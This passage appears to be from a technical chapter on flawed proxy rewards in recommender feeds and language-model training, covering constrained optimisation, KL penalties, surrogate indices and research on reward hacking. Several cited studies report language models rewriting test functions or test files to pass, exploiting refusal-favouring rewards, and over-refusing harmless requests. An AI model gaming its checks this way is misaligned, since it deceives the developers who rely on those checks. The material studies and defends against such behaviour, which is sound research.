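| 0.8 | 8.8 | 16 | Yes |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | Yes |

Without the limit, a search that starts at 0 and takes small steps climbs to 1, since every step adds clicks. With the limit, the allowed settings form two separate ranges, from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 1. A small-step search that never breaks the limit stops at 0.2, with 5.2 clicks, and can't reach the setting that gets 10 clicks and no complaints.

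The problem arises partly because the policy has only a single setting. When policies are unrestricted, those that meet a set of average limits always form one connected region in the space of visit counts, because any blend of two allowed policies is also allowed. A policy that could show some users the feed of friends and others the feed of discoveries could move from one feed to the other by changing how many users get each, without showing anyone a jumble of the two.

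This suggests a practical way across: giving 1% of users the complete new feed and then enlarging the group, which keeps complaints at zero throughout. The other way is to let the search break the limit during training, as a Lagrangian search does if its multiplier starts low and rises slowly. Once the search passes the halfway point, every further step increases clicks and reduces complaints. Breaking the limit is harmless in a simulator, but on a live feed it means showing real people the jumbled feed.

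### Protecting shares and comments at Kuaishou

In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023), Cai, Xue and colleagues at Kuaishou used a constrained Markov decision process to recommend short videos. They aimed to maximise total watch time without letting shares, downloads and comments fall too far.

Ordinary Lagrangian methods proved hard to use, partly because the feedback signals arrive at such different rates. Every view produces some watch time, but a user may watch dozens of videos without sharing or commenting on one. When a single model estimates the combined long-term value of all the signals, watch time dominates the estimate. These methods also have several multipliers to set, and trying many combinations takes too long because each one requires a full training run.

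Their method has two stages. The first trains a separate policy for each protected response, which tries to maximise that response and nothing else. The second trains the policy that users will see. It maximises watch time but pays a penalty for choosing differently from the first-stage policies. With one protected response, the second stage aims for

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{protected}}(a \mid s)\; e^{A(s,a)/\lambda},$$

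where $A(s,a)$ is the watch-time advantage of video $a$. Suppose the protected policy picks a cookery clip 80% of the time and a drama 20%, and the drama's watch-time advantage is higher by 1. With $\lambda = 10$, the final policy picks the drama 22% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$ it does so 40% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.2$, 97%.

This differs slightly from the original problem. The designers wanted a minimum number of interactions, but the method only requires the policy to resemble one that gets many. The second stage doesn't check whether the minimum is met.

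The researchers tested the method live on a popular short-video platform. The table shows changes relative to the platform's default ranking model. "Weighted sum" is a policy trained on watch time plus a fixed multiple of interactions.

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| First stage only (interactions) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
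| Both stages | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage policy did best on watch time and kept most of the first stage's gains in shares and downloads. Comments fell, which Cai and colleagues attribute to a natural trade-off with watch time. They count changes of 1% in interactions and 0.1% in watch time as statistically significant, so the fall in comments and the method's watch-time lead over the weighted sum may both be noise. The models trained for a couple of days and the comparison lasted one day, which is too short to show whether people came back more often. The company has since fully launched the method.

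The weighted sum used a fixed multiplier, so it doesn't test the adaptive one. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, explains that the researchers fixed the multiplier in a similar comparison method because the update rule needs a limit, which they found hard to choose in practice. In their own method, they gave every protected response the same fixed multiplier because that was more practical in production, though they expect separate values would do better. With an adaptive multiplier, a company has to decide how many shares are enough instead of how many seconds of watch time a share is worth, and it may not know either.

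Tighter constraints could also reduce the interactions they were meant to protect. In an offline test on KuaiRand, a public set of short-video records, Cai and colleagues raised the shared multiplier from 0.00001 to 0.1. Watch time fell, as expected, but interactions peaked at 0.0001. The researchers say only that overly strong constraints interfere with learning. One possible reason is that the test protected four responses. A very large multiplier forces the policy to resemble all four first-stage policies at once, and the resulting compromise may not produce any of the responses well.

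The effect isn't universal. In a similar test on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, reported in the 2022 version, a larger multiplier improved most of the protected ratings. Both tests reweighted old records to estimate how a new policy would have performed, which is less reliable than trying the policy on users.

### Capping a reward that can't be trusted

Designers can also use a requirement to limit the damage from a bad proxy, whereas in the cases so far the reward was right and the requirement protected something else. In the incomplete-proxy recommender, true value peaked at 20 when ad revenue and engagement quality were each at 5. If the designers cap both at 5, the system gains nothing by raising either one further.

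However, the cap alone doesn't make the system keep diversity and well-being at 5. A state in which both have fallen to zero gets the same capped score, although its true value is only 10.

Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for language models in 2023. Developers often train these models to score well on a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between responses to predict what people prefer. Pushing the score too high eventually makes the responses worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of the method that uses one reward model instead of several rewards. The researchers first train without a cap on the score and compare the results with scores from a more trusted "gold" model to find the level at which the reward stops being a good guide. They then train a new policy to reach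 that level while staying as close as possible to the original model, because the cap alone isn't enough to keep the responses good. Finding the right level requires a trusted evaluator, which a platform may not have.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, cap only the part of the reward that seems to come from hacking. They compare a language model before and after training and learn a reward that explains how its responses changed. They break this reward into many small features and flag those that contribute unusually heavily to a set of roughly 100 to 500 responses that people have already labelled as hacked. For a model that had learned to write overly long responses, the flagged features included restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

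The flagged features add up to a hacking score, and the rest of the reward is the clean part. One repair retrains the model on the clean part alone. Another also subtracts a fixed multiple of the hacking score. A third maximises the clean part while keeping the average hacking score below a cap, typically 10–20% of its original level. It enforces the cap with a multiplier on the hacking score that rises whenever hacking exceeds the cap.

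| Repair | True score | Gap between proxy and true score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Stay close to the original model | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Clean part only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Fixed penalty on hacking | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Cap on hacking | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |

The last column comes from a separate test on models that had become too cautious. The cap did about as well as the fixed penalty, so its main advantage is that nobody has to tune the penalty, though someone still has to choose the cap. Both did much better than only keeping the model close to the original, which limits good changes along with bad ones.

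Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs labelled examples, and so some idea of what the hacking looks like. A trick that nobody had noticed would have no labelled examples. They also say that the adjustable multiplier guarantees that hacking stays below the cap once training converges, but this applies only to the hacking that their features measure. The hacking score was higher for the hacked response in 86–91% of pairs of hacked and normal responses, so training could push the model towards the kinds of hacking that score low.

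### Gaming the requirement

How well a requirement works depends on how it is measured, and the measure is often another proxy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a standard set-up for language models in which developers maximise the score from one reward model and set minimum scores on others. A minimum score for harmlessness therefore constrains only a model's prediction of what people would call harmless.

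Suppose a feed may contain at most 20% clickbait, as judged by a classifier. Ordinary clickbait gets 10 clicks per 100 views, and the classifier always flags it. Useful posts get 5 clicks, and the classifier never flags them. Creators then learn to write disguised clickbait, which gets 9 clicks and which the classifier flags only one time in ten.

| Situation | Feed with the most clicks | Clicks per 100 views | Flagged | Actually clickbait |
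|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | All ordinary clickbait | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Cap, before disguised clickbait | 20% ordinary clickbait, 80% useful | 6 | 20% | 20% |
| Cap, after disguised clickbait | 11% ordinary clickbait, 89% disguised | 9.1 | 20% | 100% |

The cap worked well until disguised clickbait provided an easy way around it. After that, the system still met the requirement exactly, but every post in the feed was clickbait. Testing the classifier beforehand might not have helped. If 95% of the clickbait in the test data was ordinary, the classifier would have caught 95.5% of all the clickbait in the test, compared with 20% in the final feed. If a disguised clickbait post had received only 4 clicks, the system would have chosen useful posts instead and the cap would have kept working.

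A faulty measurement usually does less harm in a requirement than in an objective. A system that maximises a harmlessness score always gains by finding new ways to raise it, but one that only has to reach a minimum score gains nothing by going higher.

The multiplier can mislead engineers. Before disguised clickbait appears, loosening the cap by one percentage point would add 0.05 clicks per 100 views. Afterwards it would add only about 0.01, because the system can already get most of those clicks without breaking the rule. Engineers could easily conclude from this drop in the multiplier that the requirement has become easy to meet. To find out what had happened, they would need people to read a random sample of posts in the new feed, including those the classifier passed.

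## What happens when the search gets stronger

A flaw in a reward does no harm until a search finds it. In the three-feed example, users got the best feed only because the search was too weak to reach the clickbait. This suggests that a stronger search makes a flawed reward more harmful. Experiments since 2022 mostly support this, but the effect depends on whether the added strength comes from a larger model, more attempts at each task or longer training.

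### Early evidence

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the claim in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four simulated environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing model size or training time. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. Some of these shifts were sudden. In a traffic simulation like the one described earlier, larger networks learned to block the on-ramps to keep the average speed high, and a team that had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning.

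Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a more gradual decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model's responses against the proxies. The true reward rose and then fell.

One of their search methods, *best-of-n*, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They found that the gain in true reward roughly follows

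$$G(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen responses are from the model's usual ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The table uses invented values of 1 and 0.25.

| Responses to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
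| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The first ten responses produce most of the benefit. Going from 100 responses to 10,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and makes the result worse, although the proxy score keeps rising.

Larger proxy reward models were more robust to this optimisation pressure. But when Gao and colleagues optimised a larger language model against the same proxy, it gained less than a smaller one and did not over-optimise more. This result and later ones don't fit a simple rule that more capable systems exploit more.

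### Predicting when cheating takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the largest recent set of measurements, from 325 training runs in which language models could solve programming problems or cheat. In most runs, the prompt said that a function called "run_tests" would check the solution but didn't show the function, so a model could write its own version that approved anything. In the others, the model could earn full reward by memorising the examples in the problem statement. *SimHack* defines the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

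A model that cheated more before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner, but increasing the number of attempts per problem, which the researchers varied from 16 to 64, could bring onset forward. They suggest this is because training can reinforce only hacks that appear among the attempts. If one attempt in a thousand is a hack, the chance of at least one appearing is 1.6% in 16 attempts and 6.2% in 64. Mei and colleagues found the same slow start for good actions with tiny probabilities, but here the delay protects the true objective.

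Training on easy problems first, as teams often do, led to an earlier onset of hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems come late in training, when few honest solutions compete with hacks.

To predict onset, their simulator tracks the probability that the model will solve each problem, hack it or do something else. It learns from real runs how an attempt at one problem changes these probabilities for the others. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups. For comparison, they used five real runs of each set-up to predict another five.

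| Method | Average error in the typical onset | Correlation between predicted and real order of set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Both methods had zero error in one set-up. Excluding that set-up raises the average error to 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs, so the simulator is still more accurate. But the simulator was barely better than the real runs at predicting an unusually early onset, which is what a cautious team would most want to know.

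The researchers also used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems legitimately before then. A team that stops training before hacking begins could therefore train longer, although the loophole remained.

### When larger models exploit less

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that were meant to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A better reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged whether each response was a reward hack.

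| Model size (billions of parameters) | Hacks with the form-only reward | Hacks with the answer-checking reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked less under both rewards, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues often found, possibly because a larger model can earn reward honestly more often, so cheating has less of an advantage. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, blocking the on-ramp earned more reward than any honest policy the agents found. The form-only reward was still unsafe for the largest model, whose responses were worse than before this training in 54.9% of comparisons.

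The training algorithm also mattered. Yao and colleagues compared three algorithms under an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. All three generate several responses to a prompt and reinforce those that score higher than the others. *RLOO* compares each response's reward with the average of the rest. *GRPO* compares it with the average of the whole group, then divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. *DAPO* is a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely responses gain probability faster.

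Suppose one of eight responses contains the magic phrase and gets a reward of 5, while the others each get $-1$. RLOO gives that response an advantage of $5 - (-1) = 6$. GRPO gives it about 2.6, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the exploit increases.

| Algorithm | Hacks, 2 billion parameters | Hacks, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% |
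| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% |

The ranges for RLOO and GRPO cover all the model sizes in this test. RLOO raised the proxy fastest in the smallest model and did more damage than GRPO at every size. Smaller training steps might make RLOO as safe as GRPO. If so, GRPO's advantage is partly that it searches more slowly.

It is hard to know how much of this applies to feeds. In coding tasks, hidden tests show whether a program works, and a model either replaced the test function or didn't, so researchers can count hacks and tell when they began. There is no clear line between clickbait and a good headline, and no hidden test shows whether a reader was glad to have clicked. Deng and colleagues' simulator also needs a reliable way to detect hacks, and it predicts new runs only on the same pool of problems. Yao and colleagues studied one family of models and used another model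 from that family as the judge.

### Recommenders that learn from another model

Some companies now use *generative recommenders*, which generate the next item's identifying code piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. Designers first train the model to imitate what users did. They may then train it to earn a high score from a reward model, often the company's existing ranking model.

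That ranker learned from items users had already seen. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OxygenREC-v2* that the ranker scores unfamiliar items unreliably, so the recommender can get higher scores without making better recommendations. A generative recommender can search the whole catalogue, so it can easily find items the ranker misjudges.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, found this in offline tests reported in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*. They compared the reward model's scores with how often a list of ten suggestions included the item the user chose next.

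| Training | Reward model's click score | User's next item in the top ten | Invalid item codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.198 | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| Reward model only (GRPO) | 0.216 | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| Fixed mix of both | 0.239 | 11.06% | 0.59% |

Training on the reward model alone raised the model's score while the recommendations got worse. The fixed mix raised the score even more but barely improved the recommendations. In a live test, the mix produced no statistically significant gain in item page views, click-through rate or time spent.

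Xu and colleagues then tried to work out when to trust the ranker. Across all cases, re-sorting 50 candidates by its score moved the user's next item up by about half a place. With 128 candidates, it moved the item down slightly. When the recommender had placed the item outside its top third, the ranker looked much more useful, moving the item up by 11 places out of 50. Part of that gain is automatic, because a random order would have moved those items up by about 5 places.

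The AdaGRPO method uses the reward model only when the recommender has ranked the right item low and the ranker scores that item well above several irrelevant ones. Otherwise, the recommender just imitates users. This raised the share of correct top-ten lists to 11.63% by the end of training and kept invalid codes to 0.27%. In its own live test, item page views rose by 0.43%, click-through rate by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%, all statistically significant.

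The two live tests don't show that AdaGRPO beat the fixed mix, because they ran in different weeks of March against different versions of the production system. AdaGRPO also hasn't solved the problem of a stronger search. The researchers limited training to one week of data, partly because training on more data with the standard method led to more reward hacking and a sharp drop in correct recommendations.

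Several of the same researchers also tried limiting the reward itself. *GenRec* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward of zero to items that failed a relevance check, and kept an imitation term in the training objective. With both limits, the user's next item was among 50 suggestions 74.4% of the time, up from 71.9% before training on the reward. Without the relevance check, the figure fell to 70.2%, although the reward model still scored the suggestions higher than it had before that training. This version also produced fewer invalid codes than the one with the check. It had apparently learned to write codes of real items that scored well but didn't suit the user, so a team that watched only for invalid codes would have judged it the better model.

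### Learning directly from users

A company can also drop the reward model and use what people do with the recommendations. The OneRec Team's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a live comparison of the two approaches at Kuaishou. The feedback reward was based on how long someone played a video compared with other videos of similar length in that person's history. Videos in the top quarter counted as successes, "dislikes" counted as failures, and training ignored the rest.

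The table shows changes on the main Kuaishou app, relative to an older generative recommender.

| Outcome | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

The policy trained on user feedback did slightly better on time in the app, which Kuaishou considers its most important metric, while the policy trained on the reward model did much better on most forms of interaction. But the reward model combined several goals, the feedback reward measured mainly playing time, and each policy did well at roughly what its designers had rewarded. The comparison therefore can't separate the harm done by reward-model errors from the effect of rewarding different goals.

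The results also depended on which system's recommendations people were responding to. When Kuaishou trained its new system only on responses to its traditional recommender, watch time rose by 1.1% but comments fell by 5.0%. When the training data also included responses to the new system's own choices, watch time rose by 0.6% and comments by 6.4%. Feedback on a system's own choices reflects how people respond to the policy it is moving towards.

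Direct feedback avoids the errors of a model that predicts how people will respond, but it is still a proxy, as YouTube's watch time is. If there are videos that people finish and regret, a strong search for videos with high playing time will find them, even though the playing time is recorded accurately.

It also gives the system no information about videos that nobody has seen. When Kuaishou sent all of a test group's requests to OneRec-V2, views of newly added videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on its Lite app. The researchers call this a critical challenge. Tang and colleagues instead reward the recommender for reproducing items that users went on to click or buy. This leaves no reward model to exploit, but it has a similar weakness, because the recommender gets no credit for a good item that the user never found.

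### Charging for distance from a trusted policy

The most common limit on search is a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reward training. The system maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $R$ is the proxy reward, $y$ is a possible choice and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the policies are identical and large when the new policy often does things the reference policy rarely did. An unrestricted search settles on

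$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy shows ordinary articles 99% of the time and a rare kind of post 1% of the time. The proxy gives an article 1 point and the rare post 3. Showing only the rare post would mean a divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. With $\beta = 0.5$, that policy would score $3 - 2.3 = 0.7$, worse than the 1.02 for keeping the reference policy. The best policy shows the rare post more than 1% of the time, but not always.

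The last two columns compare the outcome when the rare post is clickbait, with a true value of −1, to the outcome when it really is worth 3. Articles have a true value of 1.

| $\beta$ | Share of rare posts | True value if they are clickbait | True value if they are excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 0.25 | 96.8% | −0.94 | 2.94 |

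The penalty depends only on how rare the post was under the reference policy, so it doesn't distinguish posts the policy avoided for a good reason from posts nobody had tried properly. It protects against the first kind but needlessly discourages the second. The exploit's share also rises steeply as the penalty weight $\beta$ falls, so setting $\beta$ slightly too low can let an exploit take over.

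In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty gave no better trade-off between true reward and distance than stopping training earlier, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

### Rare exploits with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward by occasionally choosing an extremely overrated option. It does this so rarely that its divergence from the reference policy stays small.

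Suppose the reference policy has a $1/t^3$ chance of producing a choice that scores at least $t$. Ordinary choices score about 0, and overrated choices are no better than ordinary ones.

| Score of the exploit | Chance under the reference policy | Chance under the new policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | $10^{-6}$ | 10% | 10 | 1.06 |
| $10^4$ | $10^{-12}$ | 1% | 100 | 0.22 |
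| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.03 |

Further down the table, the proxy gain grows and the penalty shrinks, so raising $\beta$ doesn't help for long. True value doesn't change.

With light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a normal distribution, an exploit with a score of $t$ has a probability of roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. Once $t is large enough, making the exploit more common increases divergence more than it increases reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that if such errors are also independent of true value, loosening the penalty can raise true value without limit. They examined existing reward models, and the tails looked light. A feed score made only of probabilities multiplied by fixed weights has a maximum, so it can't have heavy tails. A reward based on raw counts, such as the total shares a post eventually gets, may be riskier.

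In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a different measure of distance, which compares how often the two policies visit each state instead of only the choices they make in a given state. If a feed shows one extra football clip a day, each choice changes only slightly, but after a year the user might have quite different interests. A penalty on individual choices can stay low while that happens.

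Their measure, the chi-squared divergence, is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{[\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)]^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)},$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of visits on which a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. If $\Delta$ is the gain over that policy in average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward under it, then

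$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part that tracks the true reward and a part unrelated to it. The square-root term is the most that the unrelated part could have contributed to the proxy gain. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a $\chi^2$ of 1, true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. With a $\chi^2$ of 4, the bound is −0.25, so true reward may have fallen despite the same proxy gain.

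Chi-squared divergence is very sensitive to rare exploits. If each choice in the heavy-tail example is a single visit, it rises from about $10^4$ in the first row to $10^{12}$ in the last, while KL divergence falls. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their chi-squared penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one in four realistic settings, including language-model training. But it penalizes a rare good choice as heavily as a rare exploit, and it depends on visit counts, which are hard to measure.

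### Comparing ways to prevent cheating

The penalties above need no information about what a hack looks like. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that do. Its models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and received both the answer file and the file that tested it. A model could earn the proxy reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or rewriting the test. The researchers separately checked whether the answer was correct.

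Only two of eight models trained directly on this reward learned to cheat. The researchers then trained models to imitate about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Several models that had not cheated before then learned to cheat during reward training. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. The researchers used it to compare interventions, all of which kept cheating below 20%.

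| Intervention | True success rate during training |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to tamper with the tests | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Settled near 40% |
| Telling the model to cheat in training, then removing that instruction in use | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Smaller reward for detected cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing the cheating examples before any training | Reached about 78%, the highest |

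A cheating rate alone would have made the strict instruction look like a success, although the model had stopped solving puzzles.

With a penalty of $p$ for cheating, a cheating solution receives a reward of $1-p$, an honest solution 1 and a failure 0. If the model solves a puzzle honestly with probability $s$, cheating has the higher expected reward whenever $s < 1-p$. With a penalty of 0.25, a model would have to succeed more than 75% of the time for honesty to be the better strategy. This is probably one reason larger penalties worked better. They also reduced cheating on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

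Removing the bad examples did not change the reward or the reward training. A model could still get a perfect proxy score by rewriting the test. This model kept solving about 78% of puzzles honestly because the search started too far from the exploit to find it in the time available. With more attempts or longer training, it might have found the exploit.

Both of the best methods depend on recognising cheating. The penalty needs a detector that runs throughout training, which is easy here because every cheat edits a file. Filtering needs only one reliable check of the examples. Khalifa and colleagues note that their environment covers only obvious cheating within a single response. A recommender that gradually shifts people's tastes would be harder to detect because it doesn't edit a file.

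### The price of holding back

Every limit on search can also keep a system at a poor local optimum. To be shown half the time under a KL penalty, an option that the reference policy chose with probability $q$ needs a proxy advantage of

$$\beta\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The required advantage is about $4.6\beta$ for something the old policy did 1% of the time and $9.2\beta$ for something it did 0.01% of the time. A new kind of post therefore has to look much better than a familiar one, even if the old policy had no good reason for not trying it. If the old policy never did something ($q = 0$), no advantage is large enough.

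The right amount of restraint can lie in a narrow range. In the three-feed example, suppose a search can reach any feed but loses a fixed number of points for each post it replaces. With a penalty of 1 point per post, it stays with the mediocre feed A. At 0.4 it moves to C, the best feed for users, and at 0.2 it chooses ten clickbait posts. Only a penalty between about 0.33 and 0.5 leads to C, and the designers can't identify that range from the proxy scores alone.

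## Changing what the ranking is asked to maximise

The limits in the previous section restrict the search but leave the flawed proxy in place. Designers can also change the proxy, mostly by asking people what they thought of the posts, choosing early measures that predict later results, scoring qualities of the posts themselves, or letting users set the rules for their own feeds.

### Asking people

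A click costs nothing to record but may measure the wrong thing. A survey can ask about the right thing, but answers vary and each one takes up somebody's time. The usual way to compare two such measures is by their expected squared error,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2,$$

where bias is how far the measure is off on average and noise is the standard deviation of its random errors.

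Suppose a platform wants to know how much readers value clickbait, on a 100-point scale. Clicks overestimate this value by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so their mean squared error is $9 + 1 = 10$. An unbiased survey of $n$ readers has a standard deviation of $40/\sqrt{n}$, so its mean squared error is $1600/n$.

| Survey answers | Survey noise | Survey error | Click error | Error of the best blend |
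|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 160 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |

Clicks are the better measure when the survey has only 100 answers, despite their bias, but the survey is better once it has 400. Collecting more clicks would hardly help, because their bias alone gives an error of 9. The last column shows a weighted average of the two measures, with more weight on the one with the smaller error. This average is more accurate than either measure alone as long as their errors are independent, so a platform with few survey answers should still use its clicks.

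In a ranking, bias matters only when it differs between posts. If clicks overrated every post by 3 points, the order would still be right. Noise matters more than the table suggests, because searching for the highest score favours posts that scored well by chance. If 1,000 kinds of post are equally good and the platform surveys 400 readers about each, the kind with the highest score will typically be overrated by about 6.5 points. At the 50 cents per tweet that Milli and colleagues paid, the 400,000 answers would cost $200,000. Using a model to predict them from behaviour instead would add further errors.

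Users' honest ratings can also measure the wrong thing. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read a feed of three short posts on each, and stated their beliefs again. One feed favoured posts that people on the reader's own political side had approved of. Readers rated this feed as more "insightful", but it left them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other feed tested. Three posts per topic are very different from a real feed, but a platform that ranked by "Did you find this insightful?" would have chosen this one.

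People can also manipulate surveys. Creators can ask their fans to give high ratings, and a product team can ask its questions just after a pleasant moment. Even if nobody does this, a system that maximises predicted survey answers may learn to flatter people.

### Predicting next year from this week

Product teams that can't wait a year for a test, as in the earlier cases of ads and notifications, can predict its result from early measures. The crudest way is to use the short-run effect on a metric, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, calls this an "autosurrogate". It works badly if some of the changes that raise clicks this week also raise them next year while others lower them next year.

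A *surrogate index*, proposed by Athey and colleagues, combines several early measures. Write $S$ for a user's early behaviour, $X$ for what the company knew about the user beforehand and $Y$ for the later outcome. The company uses old records to estimate

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,].$$

It then runs a short test, calculates $\mu$ for each user from their early behaviour, and compares the averages of the test and control groups.

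Suppose a streaming service's records link each extra day of visits in the first two weeks to a 2-point higher chance of still subscribing after a year, and each finished programme to a 3-point higher chance. A new autoplay feature adds one day of visits but reduces the number of finished programmes by one. The index predicts that the one-year subscription rate will fall by 1 percentage point, but a team that tracked only visits would have launched the feature.

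*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this estimate. The first is that nothing hidden determines who gets the new feature, which random assignment ensures. The second, *surrogacy*, is that once the company knows $S$ and $X$, knowing whether a user had autoplay doesn't help it predict $Y$. This fails if autoplay irritates people in a way that shows up only when they cancel. The third, *comparability*, is that early behaviour predicts the outcome in the new test the same way it did in the old records. A price rise could change that relationship.

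Old records can mislead even when a change affects long-term outcomes only through early behaviour. Keen fans finish more programmes and also stay longer, so the records exaggerate how much finishing one more programme would lengthen anyone else's stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case called the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose 90% of subscribers almost never leave, and a change makes them watch an extra hour a week. The other 10%, who are close to leaving, watch half an hour less, and one in ten of them cancels as a result. Average viewing rises by 0.85 hours while subscriptions fall by 1 percentage point. A company would see the problem if it could tell the two groups apart in advance.

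The method has done fairly well in practice. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared predicted revenue effects with actual ones after an 18-month wait. After the first month of data, the two were statistically indistinguishable. A targeting policy trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined tests at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the extra tests a company can run on a short cycle are worth more than the reliability it loses by not waiting. This argument is good when mistakes are scattered at random over many tests, but weaker when an automated search seeks out changes that the index overrates.

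### Choosing a measure from past tests

A company that has run hundreds of tests can check which early measures moved with the later outcome. Tripuraneni, Richardson and D'Amour (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, treat combining these measures like choosing an investment portfolio. They look for the mix that best tracks the long-term effect, and the right mix depends on how noisy the new test will be.

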